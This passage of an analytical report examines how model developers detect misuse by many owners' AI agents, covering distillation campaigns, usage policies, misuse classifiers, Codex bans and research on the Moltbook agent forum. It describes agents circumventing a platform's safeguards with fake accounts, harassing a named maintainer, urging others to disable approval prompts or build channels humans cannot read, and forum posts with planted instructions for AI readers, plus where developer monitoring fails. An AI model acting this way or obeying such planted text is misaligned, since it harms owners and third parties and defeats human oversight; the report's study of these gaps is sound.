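Many of the accounts may have looked unremarkable individually. If the traffic had been spread evenly, each account would have had about 670 exchanges, which is how many requests an OpenClaw agent with a 30-minute heartbeat makes in two weeks from heartbeats alone. The prompts could also look harmless, such as Anthropic's example of one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights with complete reasoning. An ordinary business might easily send that. The pattern became clear when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

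Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. The services spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms, and replaced banned accounts with new ones. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of various types, which Anthropic says made it harder to recognise them as one operation.

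When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which was a particularly strong sign of central control.

Outsiders can't check most of these claims, because the announcement describes the evidence without including it. It also gives no estimate of how many accounts Anthropic linked by mistake. Anthropic has an interest in how readers see the case, since it competes with the three companies and uses the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips. Still, several independent kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, which is more convincing than similar prompts alone would be.

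The copying continued after the accounts were found. CyberScoop reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs, again including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distillation attacks since February.

### Why similar agents produce false links

GTG-1002 and the copying networks were centrally controlled. Such control tends to leave traces shared across accounts, such as the same payment card, requests from the same servers, or a change of plan that reaches many accounts on the same day. Independent owners of OpenClaw agents don't normally leave these traces. Ana and the forty strangers whose agents ran Chen's script have different cards and internet connections, and nobody gives them orders, but their agents use the same harness and have read the same thread.

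Agents on the same harness look alike because they share its base text and default timer. If they visit the same forum, their requests contain the same posts. Anthropic lists highly repetitive prompt structures among the hallmarks of distillation, but OpenClaw's ordinary users also produce repetitive prompts all day. Even a sudden change across many accounts can be innocent. A new OpenClaw release may alter the prompts of everyone who installs it, and thousands of owners might switch to a new model the day it comes out just to try it.

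A similarity test that rarely makes mistakes can still produce more false links than real ones when it compares many accounts. Suppose that 100,000 of a developer's accounts run OpenClaw, and that 41 of them ran the ticket script. Those 41 accounts form 820 pairs (41 × 40 ÷ 2), while all 100,000 form about 5 billion. If the test wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a million, it would create about 5,000 false links, or roughly six for every real one, even if it found all 820. If an analyst then grouped accounts by following links from one to the next, a single false link could merge two unrelated groups.

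The developer could require stronger evidence, such as a shared card or server, before linking two accounts. This would remove most of the false links but also the 820 real ones, because the 41 owners share neither. Some false links would remain, because owners who follow the same setup guide may rent servers from the same company, and the unrelated customers of a proxy service may share its accounts and servers with a company that is copying Claude.

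Anthropic reports a related problem in cybercrime, where an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. GTG-1002's methods later spread to every class of actor Anthropic investigated, and free frameworks such as PentAGI now give anyone who downloads them much of the same scaffolding. A pattern of activity that might have pointed to one group in 2025 could fit many unconnected groups a year later.

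Different tools don't prove that actors are independent, either. Anthropic found several clusters of accounts and activity that it suspects belong to affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective. They appeared to use their own tools and routines, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they were part of the same overall operation. This may well be right, though unconnected criminals who want the same kind of data could also steal it in similar ways.

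Text that passes from one agent to another is better evidence of interaction than similarity is. Chen's script is long and distinctive. If a model writes it for one account at three o'clock, and it appears at four o'clock in a tool result for another account, whose agent then runs it, the two accounts are connected whatever harness they use. In the ticket example, though, only Google can see the script being written, and only Anthropic can see it arrive and run. An analyst would have to know about the script before searching Anthropic's logs for it. The search would also return every agent that read the thread and did nothing, so the analyst would have to check which ones ran the script.

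## What usage policies forbid and what misuse classifiers look for

Suppose Anthropic searched its logs and found that Ana's agent had run Chen's ticket script. Anthropic would want to identify a rule she had broken before suspending her account. But Ana never asked for dozens of fake accounts, and she may not know that her agent opened them.

Each developer publishes a usage policy listing what customers may not do with its models. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is effective from 12 November 2026, according to the archive record in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) is effective from 20 November 2026 and replaces a version from October 2025. Google last changed its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) on 17 December 2024, almost a year before Steinberger began OpenClaw.

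### Whom the rules bind

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow the policy | Anyone who submits inputs, including through cloud platforms, resellers and other firms' products | Users of OpenAI's services | Users of the Google products that refer to it |
| Autonomous action | Users answer for their agents' actions, and a qualified person must review advice and decisions in areas such as medicine and credit | No automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review | No automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk areas without human supervision |
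| Agents dealing with other agents | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

All three policies place their duties on people and firms, so an agent's owner can break them but the agent can't. Anthropic's is the most explicit, making users responsible for the agents they "build or deploy", including what those agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Ana deployed her agent, so Anthropic can hold her responsible for the fake accounts even though strangers wrote the harness. Its policy doesn't cover someone who posts text on a forum for her agent to find, unless that person is also a customer.

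Running the script breaches Anthropic's ban on getting around the terms or guardrails of other platforms. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026), a list of examples from March, includes creating multiple accounts to circumvent a platform's safeguards. Google could plausibly treat Chen's script as abuse of another company's service, which its policy also covers. OpenAI bans deceit and fraud, but Ben's agent only remarked that a second email address gets around the limit, and only a very strict reader would suspend Ben for that. Each developer would judge its own customer under its own rule, and no rule covers the whole exchange.

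OpenAI's policy doesn't specifically mention agents. Its ban on high-stakes automation covers actions, transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services, so it probably wouldn't cover concert tickets. OpenAI's separate service terms may go further. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, people who deploy autonomous agents called Dots must give them clear instructions, limit and monitor them, and accept liability for their transactions. That summary doesn't make clear whether an OpenClaw agent would count as a Dot.

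Two other rules cover how people reach the models. OpenAI requires prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, but not for an application that only uses a model to power its features. A router seems to need approval, but a company that rents out ready-made OpenClaw agents could argue that it doesn't. Anthropic forbids services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which program is sending them. When people follow these rules, the developer at least knows which customer or program is using its models.

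Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) discussed agents under the same heading as cybersecurity. The next revision, released on 8 October 2026, comes closer to a rule about agents influencing other agents. It forbids planting content in the sources that search engines or AI systems draw on if that content misrepresents its origin or independence. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* points out that the previous version did not mention this practice. The new clause would arguably apply if one owner's ten agents posed as unconnected agents on a forum to change what other people's agents told their owners.

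The clause belongs to a section on deceptive campaigns, which brings together rules that were scattered across the old policy. Anthropic says the section applies to both political and commercial deception, in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026). The section still requires deception, so ten agents that openly belonged to one owner could all post the same bad advice without breaching it.

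### From a flag to a ban

Developers have to notice a breach before they can enforce their usage policies. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, describes a process with roughly four stages.

1. Automated systems scan usage for violations such as hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content.
2. If a project (the unit in which a customer organises its API use) consistently shows suspicious activity, Google may select it for manual review.
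3. Authorised employees read the flagged content and confirm or correct the automatic decision, following set guidelines.
4. Google may email the customer, limit or pause access, or, as a last resort for serious violations, permanently close access to the Gemini API and other Google services. The customer can appeal against a suspension or closure.

The first stage relies on misuse classifiers, which estimate how likely a piece of text is to belong to a category such as harassment. If the estimate passes a chosen threshold, the system flags the text. Some classifiers work in real time and can stop a reply before the customer receives it. Anthropic uses safeguards of this kind and says in its policy that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Customers with legitimate work in cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards.

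Google's examples all describe what a text contains, and none covers a relationship between texts, such as one agent acting on another's advice. The remark Ben's agent made about email addresses wouldn't fit any of the examples well.

The second stage can use a longer stretch of activity but, as Google describes it, only within one project. If forty owners each send one odd request from their own project, no project looks consistently suspicious. Google doesn't describe comparing projects with one another, though it may do so.

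A developer can also use a model to summarise each conversation afterwards, then combine the summaries by account or topic. An analyst could then read a page about an agent's week instead of thousands of requests, and might notice a pattern that no single message shows. But a summary can leave out the email address or line of code that would have connected one account to another. Anthropic's February study used a related method to group similar tool calls.

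Investigators also have to act before the logs are deleted. Google keeps prompts, their accompanying context and the model's outputs for 55 days to detect violations. On that schedule, logs from Moltbook's opening day, 28 January 2026, would have expired around 24 March. An investigator who noticed a pattern in April could still have read the public posts, but not Google's ordinary logs of the requests that produced them.

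The developers describe different thresholds for acting. Anthropic may warn a user it suspects of a violation, or slow down, suspend or terminate their access. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page about enforcement, says that Google notifies users once it has confirmed a violation. Repeated violations can lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account, which may also hold their email and documents.

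An owner who loses an account may not learn which of an agent's actions was responsible. In *Codex Account Just Got Banned*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user posted the ban email, which said only that recent activity had violated OpenAI's terms and usage policies, and included a button to appeal. If Ana received an email like that, she couldn't explain the violation in an appeal until she had worked out for herself that it was something her agent did overnight.

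### What threat reports count as a case

OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about misuse they have found and stopped. In an early 2025 report, OpenAI described a case it called Peer Review, in which users of a network of ChatGPT accounts asked for help with code and sales material for a tool that appeared to monitor anti-Chinese sentiment on social media. According to Engadget's *OpenAI bans Chinese accounts using ChatGPT to edit code*, the users wrote their prompts in Chinese during mainland China's business hours, and the volume and variety of their requests suggested manual typing.

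Those signs would be much less useful for OpenClaw agents. A heartbeat runs day and night, so its timing reflects a software setting and gives little evidence of when the owner is awake.

OpenAI recognised that its own records were incomplete. The surveillance tool appeared to use an open-source Meta model, and OpenAI said that assessing the impact would require input from others, including operators of open-source models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has been actively banning users if they’re suspected of malicious activities* quotes the same report as saying that connecting accounts and behaviour patterns had sometimes linked apparently unrelated activity on different platforms. OpenAI also shared findings with other companies, including Meta.

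Anthropic's September 2026 report describes about 70 websites that looked like independent local news outlets but all traced to a French advertising agency. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most attracted little attention. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic removed the Claude account involved and banned the organisation. Anthropic also blocked four accounts used by staff and contractors of Russian state media, according to The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude*.

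The number of accounts varies widely between cases. The advertising agency's network depended on one Claude account, whereas the distillation campaigns used about 24,000. In all these cases, an organisation or group directed the activity. None of them consists of agents with unconnected owners influencing one another.

That could mean such episodes rarely cause serious harm, or that developers seldom look for them. Another possible explanation is that threat reports usually describe an actor, its methods and the developer's response, which leaves no obvious place for an episode without an actor in charge. The published cases don't show which explanation is right, because they include only what a developer found and chose to disclose.

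### Five test cases

An agent might discover that it finishes tasks faster with its approval prompts switched off, and post instructions telling other agents to do the same. This is realistic, since researchers have measured how often agents on Moltbook share instructions. None of the three policies specifically forbids risky advice between agents, but all three would forbid distributing the instructions if they installed malware. Anthropic's wording would make the posting agent's owner responsible, even if the agent had copied the text from elsewhere and the owner knew nothing about it. The request behind the post would show the instructions, but not how many agents followed them.

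An agent that publishes an attack on a named person, as one did against a maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, is a much easier case. Anthropic forbids shaming and harassing individuals, OpenAI forbids harassment and defamation, and Google forbids harassment and insults. The agent's owner is responsible for the breach, but under the policies the developer decides how much it matters that the owner never asked for the post. The developer could usually find the attack from a single request, because the model's tool call contains the full text and the earlier conversation often shows what led to it. A classifier might still mistake harsh criticism for harassment, and it can't tell from the text alone whether an accusation is true.

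Suppose fifty agents all praise the same cryptocurrency token. If one person runs them and presents them as independent, this breaks Anthropic's rule against giving a false impression of how widely a view is held, and probably OpenAI's and Google's rules on spam and deception. If the agents have fifty different owners and each is just responding to the same enthusiastic thread, it is hard to identify a breach unless the posts contain false claims or hide a sponsor. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review personalised investment recommendations, but a post addressed to an entire forum isn't personalised. A single request could look the same in both cases, so a developer would have to know who controls the other 49 agents to tell them apart.

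An agent might also post that agents need a channel humans cannot read. The proposal alone breaks no rule, and private, encrypted messaging is common. The agent's owner could breach Anthropic's policy if the agent then bypassed a company's monitoring tools without permission, or OpenAI's if it used the channel to get around OpenAI's safeguards. The proposal would be visible in plain words in a single request, but it doesn't resemble hate speech or malware, so a developer would probably need a classifier designed to look for it.

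If the agents did build such a channel, the developers might still be able to read it, because when a harness decrypts a message and passes it to a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives the readable text. Visitors to the forum, and perhaps the agents' owners, would be unable to follow the conversation.

In the last case, two agents that are harmless on their own cause harm together. Dana's agent is looking for a morning appointment and Eli's for an afternoon one, at a small clinic that has only evening appointments left. Each agent reserves any free appointment, checks the time, and releases it if the time is wrong. Whenever one releases an appointment, the other reserves it. This continues all night, so patients who want an evening appointment see a full calendar.

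Neither owner has clearly broken a rule, unless the clinic's terms prohibit automated booking. Each is responsible for their own agent, but reserving an appointment and giving it back is ordinary behaviour. Each request looks harmless on its own, even though many of them together can cause harm. Dana's complete log might look odd because the same appointments keep returning, but it wouldn't show that another agent was causing this.

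### False alarms and the Codex bans

Serious cases are hard to detect even when a single session contains clear evidence, because they are rare. Suppose a developer handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are serious, and its classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that matter | 100 | 90 |
| Other sessions | 999,900 | About 1,000 |
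| Total | 1,000,000 | About 1,090 |

Only about one flag in twelve is correct, and the classifier still misses ten of the sessions it should catch. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 180 hours a day, or 23 people working eight-hour shifts. If the developer banned every flagged account without review, it would ban about eleven innocent customers for each guilty one, assuming each flag came from a different account.

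Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms alongside the 90 correct flags. Developers can do this by raising the threshold for a flag, but then the classifier usually misses more of the sessions it should catch. The classifier also performs worse when the evidence in each session is weak. In Azarafrooz's simulated attacks, softer wording roughly halved the share that two of the detectors caught. With the same drop here, the classifier would catch 45 sessions and still produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only one flag in 23 would be correct.

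Google's practice of looking for consistently suspicious projects should help separate misuse from false alarms, but less than it would if false alarms were random. In that case, a customer with 30 sessions would have about a 3% chance of at least one false alarm, but only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of two or more. In practice, a person whose legitimate work resembles misuse may trigger the same classifier every day, and repeated flags then make an innocent customer look worse.

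Security researchers and hobbyists who reverse engineer devices are in this position. Reverse engineering means taking a product or program apart to learn how it works, often by decompiling software into code that a person can read. Attackers use the same techniques to find weaknesses. In autumn 2026, a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything made this work much easier for people using AI programming agents, including OpenAI's Codex. They used it to remove tracking from smart TVs and to revive devices that manufacturers had abandoned.

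The news site 404 Media reported on 10 November that some Codex users had received warnings or lost their OpenAI accounts for "cyber abuse". VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) summarises that report and dates several complaints. On 12 October, a user said OpenAI had banned their four-year-old account after they tried the tool with Codex. On 23 October, a user called log4j, who had been examining Samsung TVs, reported a ban that cost about $500. The user said the work was entirely local and never involved finding or exploiting vulnerabilities.

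OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni replied on 26 October that "there is no prohibition against reverse engineering with codex". He called the blocks mostly accidental, attributed them to difficult decision boundaries, and said a fix was coming. On 2 November, however, another developer reported getting a cyber abuse warning after using Codex for a security review of their own code.

These reports come from the users themselves, and outsiders can't check what else they did. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản* reports that OpenAI had not confirmed by 28 October which activity caused log4j's ban. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* found no evidence that removing advertisements or tracking had triggered the restrictions. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many people it banned or whether it will restore their accounts.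 Still, Gogineni's reply is good evidence that at least some of the enforcement was a mistake.

OpenAI's policy forbids compromising another person's system. Whether log4j broke it therefore depends partly on who owned the TV, which the code being decompiled doesn't show. Codex is also OpenAI's own harness, so these mistakes happened where OpenAI should find it easiest to follow a session.

Claude Code users reported refusals to decompile software, but VPNLab found no reports of Anthropic banning them. A refusal is less severe than a ban, but both can lead users to go elsewhere. Matt Brown, a security researcher, told 404 Media that AI companies' filters err on the strict side. He is buying hardware to run models himself, where their developers can't see what he does. He has already used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank.

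## Episodes that run across many owners' agents: the evidence from Moltbook

Nobody directed the spread of Chen's ticket script or meant for Dana's and Eli's agents to fill up a clinic's calendar, but both examples are invented. Moltbook is an obvious place to look for real ones, because agents with thousands of different owners posted there publicly, and researchers have collected and studied much of what they wrote.

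### What counts as an episode

In an episode, at least one agent must do something because of what another agent wrote or did. Being active in the same place at the same time is not enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes the basic step, in which one bot's output becomes another bot's input. A rough test is whether an agent would still have acted as it did without the other agent's contribution. Ana's agent, for example, would not have run the script if Chen's agent had never posted it.

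A person can start an episode. If Chen had typed the script himself and told his agent to post it, forty strangers' agents would still have found it on the forum and run it without being asked. Much of the argument about Moltbook has been over whether agents or people came up with the posts. Who came up with them matters for other reasons, but it doesn't settle whether the agents influenced one another afterwards.

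Other kinds of activity can leave similar traces:

| What is happening | In the ticket example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| An episode | Forty strangers' agents read Chen's thread and run the script | The script reaches each agent before the agent runs it |
| One operator with many accounts | Chen sets up forty agents and tells them all to run the script | A shared owner, payment card or server, or closely matched timing |
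| Many agents doing the same thing separately | Forty agents each work out the trick with a second email address | A common source, such as the same model or instructions, and no contact between the agents |
| A person posing as an agent | Chen posts the script from his own keyboard, under an agent's name | No request to any model behind the post |

### One operator with many accounts

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* has the best figures on who was behind Moltbook's accounts. On 31 January 2026, its researchers found a database key in the code the site sends to every visitor's browser. Such keys are harmless if the database has access rules, but Moltbook's had none, so the key gave access to the whole database. It listed 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner.

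That average is easy to misread, because the site didn't limit registrations. If the total included all of the million accounts that Wiz's Gal Nagli says he told his agent to register, the other owners averaged about 30 agents each. Most accounts never posted. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1,312,238 posts from the forum's first 40 days and found 120,811 accounts that had written at least one.

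Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, suggest that the silent accounts could be a dormant botnet. This seems unlikely for most of them, because an account can't read a post or follow an instruction unless a harness is running for it, and registering accounts in a loop doesn't start a harness for each one.

Riegler and Gautam, of the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, studied 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from Moltbook's first 72 hours. Even then, a few accounts produced much of the worst material. The researchers found 506 posts with embedded instructions aimed at any agent that read them. One account posted 60 times, almost always with the same hidden instructions for AI readers to upvote the post and follow certain accounts. Another account wrote 17 of the 28 comments that contained commands for readers to run.

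The concentration became more extreme in February. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found four accounts that had written 131,399 comments between them, nearly all on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts, but accepts that their comments, which were more varied in content than usual, could point to several operators.

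Li puts the four accounts' share at 32% of all comments, but the data included only 447,043 of the 3.86 million comments posted in the two weeks, so their share across the whole forum could have been far lower. Still, 131,399 comments is far more than four accounts would ordinarily post.

10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, describes two spam campaigns that peaked at around 5,000 posts in a single minute. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) covers 27,269 agents over nine days, and its project page reports 141 accounts with variations on the name "coalition_node", all under one operator. The paper also found signs of coordination in 13.7% of agents, but those signs include duplicated text and overlapping hours of activity, which agents on the same harness can produce without coordinating.

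"The Coalition" is harder to interpret. Riegler and Gautam treat this submolt, with 110 posts from 84 agents, as a coordinated movement because of its talk of power and of purging other agents. The public posts don't show whether the agents had 84 owners or one, or whether any agent changed its behaviour after reading them.

A model developer might have found some of these operators more easily than the researchers did. If all 141 "coalition_node" accounts used one API key, the developer would have seen one customer with an unusual workload. But a spam program that posts the same text thousands of times doesn't need a model, and if it didn't use one, no developer received any requests from it.

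### People posing as agents

Manik and Wang (2026) state in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* that their data "contains no human-generated content" and that autonomous agents wrote every post and comment. The data comes from an archive that Simula built by recording the forum's public activity. The archive can show which account a post appeared under, but not who or what wrote it.

Wiz's findings mean the claim cannot be defended as a general statement about Moltbook. A person could publish as an agent by sending the site an ordinary web request. The exposed database also held every registered agent's login token, so anyone who found the database could take over any account. The Wiz researchers proved they could edit existing posts by changing the text of one. Moltbook fixed the last of the vulnerabilities at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

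None of this shows how many posts people wrote. Nagli concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", in a blog post that Fortune (2026) quoted on 2 February. A person who operates a fleet of bots may still leave the writing to a model, so the claim is more about who controlled the bots than who wrote the posts.

Fixing the database didn't end the problem. Moltbook later required agents to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out humans, but 10a Labs found that people could solve it by hand or with a language model and then post through a program. The CAPTCHA also doesn't stop an owner from dictating a post to a real agent, which security researchers quoted by The Decoder say is trivial to do.

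Some of the most famous Moltbook material never appeared on the forum. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that many of the most popular posts on X about Moltbook were fake, and that several about agents wanting to talk privately seem to have been advertising for commercial services. But it also notes that the volume of posts suggests much of Moltbook did come from bots.

Posting volume alone can show that software was involved, but not whether the software was an agent. The busiest account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes around the clock. No person could keep that up by hand, but a simple script could do it as well as an agent could. The paper states that it did not check that the accounts were non-human.

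Li made the most ambitious attempt to separate agents acting on their own from agents that people were prompting. Li reasoned that a heartbeat wakes an agent on a schedule, while a person gives instructions at irregular times. So Li calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the gaps between each author's posts. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, which is very regular, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but give a figure above 1.

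| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Authors | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The method needs at least five posts per author, which rules out 46,094 of the 55,932 authors, or 82%. So the finding that most of Moltbook was under human influence is based on the remaining 18%.

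Irregular gaps can also have innocent causes. Posts at 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours apart could come from an agent on a laptop whose owner closes the lid at night. An agent may also run on schedule and choose not to post. A regular pattern isn't proof of autonomy either, since a person can schedule a script. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a paper about online markets that borrows Li's method, makes the more modest claim that regular timing is consistent with automation.

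Li had no set of posts whose origin was already known, so he or she mainly checked the method against Moltbook's shutdown after the Wiz discovery. When the site came back on 3 February, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand because it had reset every agent's login. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the authors who posted had irregular timing. Li takes this to confirm that people came back before autonomous agents did.

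Elsewhere, though, Li reports that the share of regular posters jumped to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February, and attributes this to heartbeat agents coming back first because they needed no manual setup. The two explanations can't both be right. If every owner had to log in again, the first agents back were those whose owners were paying attention, and an attentive owner may well have an agent that runs by itself. The length of the shutdown is also uncertain, because Li gives it as 44 hours but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart.

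The method is more persuasive about the origins of Moltbook's most publicized themes. Li traced six themes that had made headlines, including claims of consciousness, a crab-themed religion called Crustafarianism and manifestos against humanity, to the first account that posted about each. None of those accounts posted at clearly regular intervals. This is a reason not to present the themes as ideas that agents came up with unprompted, though it doesn't prove that people wrote the posts.

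Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) are more cautious, and say in *Let There Be Claws* that public traces alone can't show how much of the activity came from human prompting and how much from agent autonomy. Riegler's early assessment described bots attacking bots, but he seems to have moved some way from that account. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* reports his later view that people were manipulating the bots too.

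### Shared instructions and shared models

One of Li's six themes was the phrase "my human", which agents used for their owners. It appeared in 17.2% of content before the shutdown. The phrase came from Moltbook's skill file, which included a suggestion that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. Thousands of agents could have picked it up there without ever reading each other's posts.

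Zerhoudi and colleagues tested how far such files controlled the forum. They recovered 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files from the Wayback Machine, identified six changes over the 40 days, and looked at what the agents did after each one. Limits on posting and filters on content had an immediate effect. Gentle advice, such as to upvote good posts, had almost no effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist that agents carry out at each visit. When the site redesigned that checklist at the start of March, posts per day fell by half.

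The agents had all downloaded the same new file, but from outside, a change like that could look like thousands of agents agreeing to be quieter. A model developer would have been well placed to notice the shared file, because an agent that fetches the checklist sends it to the model. Zerhoudi and colleagues had to reconstruct the changes from archived copies, whereas any developer whose model ran a few Moltbook agents would have received each new version soon after it appeared.

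Agents may also write similar posts because they run on the same model. Platformer notes that Claude powers many of the agents on Moltbook and has a documented tendency to drift into talk of consciousness when it converses with copies of itself. Two owners who both chose Claude might therefore find their agents writing similar posts about the nature of existence, even if neither agent had seen the other's post. Under the test of removing one agent's contribution, the other agent's post would probably still appear.

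### How much the agents influenced one another

Manik and Wang looked for signs of influence in how agents replied to instructions. Their data covers 14,490 agents, 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They classed a post as likely to induce action if it contained at least one word or phrase that suggests an instruction, such as "run", "use", "must" or "how to", and 7,173 posts (18.4%) did. They then sorted the comments by keyword and found that warnings were more common under these posts than under others, while hostile replies were rare under both.

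The researchers interpret this as agents enforcing norms on each other. A warning that responds to a post is the smallest kind of episode, since it wouldn't exist without the post. But the word list is crude. "You must see this sunset" would count as an instruction, and a comment may contain the word "risky" because the post was about risk. The researchers acknowledge that they had no access to the agents' reasoning or tool use, so they couldn't tell whether any agent followed an instruction or decided against it because of a warning.

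10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts and judged 18.28% to be toxic, manipulative or malicious, which is very close to the figure above but measures something different. Most of these were in the manipulative category, where the human reviewers disagreed with the model most often. The count of malicious posts is more reliable. There were 3,378, about 1.5% of the total, and they included attempts to steal passwords and to get agents to install untrusted skills. Posts of this kind show only that someone tried. That applies to Riegler and Gautam's examples too, although they say these demonstrate effective manipulation between AIs.

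Studies of who replied to whom found little real conversation on Moltbook. Price and colleagues analysed 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from its first twelve days. Only about 1% of the connections between agents ran in both directions. The median time between an account's first and last visible action was two and a half minutes.

Zerhoudi and colleagues put the two-way share at 3.3% over a longer period, compared with 22% to 60% on platforms for people. They found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, and that in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply. The median wait for a first comment was 55 seconds. Thousands of agents check in every half hour, so several arrive every second, and a quick comment may reflect the timing of a scheduled check-in rather than interest in the post.

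Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) give a more positive account in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*. They found little negative language in their sample of 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments, and they describe the community as constructive and engaged in collaborative problem solving. They assume that the agents were autonomous without testing it.

The paper's own network figures suggest less collaboration. The average number of connections per agent (4.164) and the density of the network (0.011) imply that it contained around 380 agents. The researchers divided these into 366 groups whose members could all reach one another by following the direction of replies. Nearly every agent must therefore have been in a group by itself, which means that agents rarely got replies from those they had replied to.

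Missing data explains part of this. The interface that Price and colleagues used returned at most 100 comments per post and left out replies to comments, so their data could not include long exchanges. Ting and colleagues wanted 10,000 posts but collected fewer because of Moltbook's download limits. The study by Zerhoudi and colleagues is much larger and found a similar pattern, so it is unlikely that the missing data contained rich conversations.

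Agents can influence each other without conversing. In the ticket example, Ana's agent runs the script without replying to Chen's agent, so a map of replies would show no connection between them. An experiment can detect this kind of influence. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that harmless tracked content on the forum drew requests from more than 1,000 agent endpoints in over 70 countries in under a week. Reading a post evidently led agents on many different people's machines to act.

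Single operators produced some of the largest bursts of activity on Moltbook, and shared files and models explain much of what looked like collective behaviour. People could also write as agents, though nobody has shown how often they did. Some episodes did involve real interaction between different owners' agents, but the ones researchers could document were mostly short, with one agent posting and others reacting once. 10a Labs argues that instructions can still spread through such a system and lead to outcomes that no single person controls. That risk seems real, but the public posts contain no well-documented case of a long chain of reactions.

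### What a developer would have received

When a model reads a thread, its developer receives the posts, but not the reasoning, memory files or other actions of agents that run on other companies' models. How much of an episode a developer can see therefore depends on how many of the agents involved run on its models.

Suppose ten agents take part in a thread, and each independently has a 0.4 probability of being served by a particular developer. The 0.4 figure is invented.

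| The developer serves | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the ten | 1 − 0.6¹⁰ | 0.994 |
| Two particular agents, such as the one that wrote a script and one that ran it | 0.4² | 0.16 |
| All ten | 0.4¹⁰ | 0.0001 |

The developer would almost certainly have only a partial view of the thread. On average it would serve four of the ten agents. It could read the instructions and earlier conversation that led to each of those four agents' posts, but only the published posts of the other six.

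The independence assumption is probably false. Owners who follow the same setup guide may choose the same model, and friends copy each other. If one person runs all ten agents on one account, the developer serves either all of them or none, and both probabilities become 0.4. In general, correlation between owners' choices raises both the chance that a developer sees everything and the chance that it sees nothing.

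A developer that serves at least one agent in a thread may still not receive the whole thread, because an agent receives only what was there when it looked. Since so few authors on Moltbook went back to their threads, a developer that served only the first poster would usually have received only the opening post. If each of the ten agents reads everything above it and then posts once, the developer needs to serve one of the later agents to receive most of the thread. The chance that it serves at least one of the last three is 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78. Agents that read without posting would improve the odds, and a popular thread may have had many of them.

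Outside researchers could see more of the public posts than any developer could see in its own logs. They could download posts from every account, whichever company's model had produced them, and compare hundreds of thousands at a time. A developer's staff could have downloaded the same posts. But the researchers couldn't see how those posts were produced, which is why so much of their work consists of guessing at origins from timing and vocabulary.

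A developer could have replaced some of that guesswork with a search. If an agent running on Claude posted about consciousness, for example, Anthropic would have received the request that produced the post and could check whether that request began with the standard wake-up message or with an owner typing "write something spooky about being alive". One request might be enough, whereas Li's method needs five posts to classify an author. Some cases would stay unclear, for instance if an owner had written a taste for spooky topics into the agent's personality file weeks earlier.

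The same search would be less useful for identifying people posing as agents. If Anthropic found no request behind a post, a person might have written it, but so might an agent running on Gemini or on a model run at home. Ruling out an agent would require logs from every company involved, and even those wouldn't cover models run at home.

### What the developer, the forum and the owner can each observe

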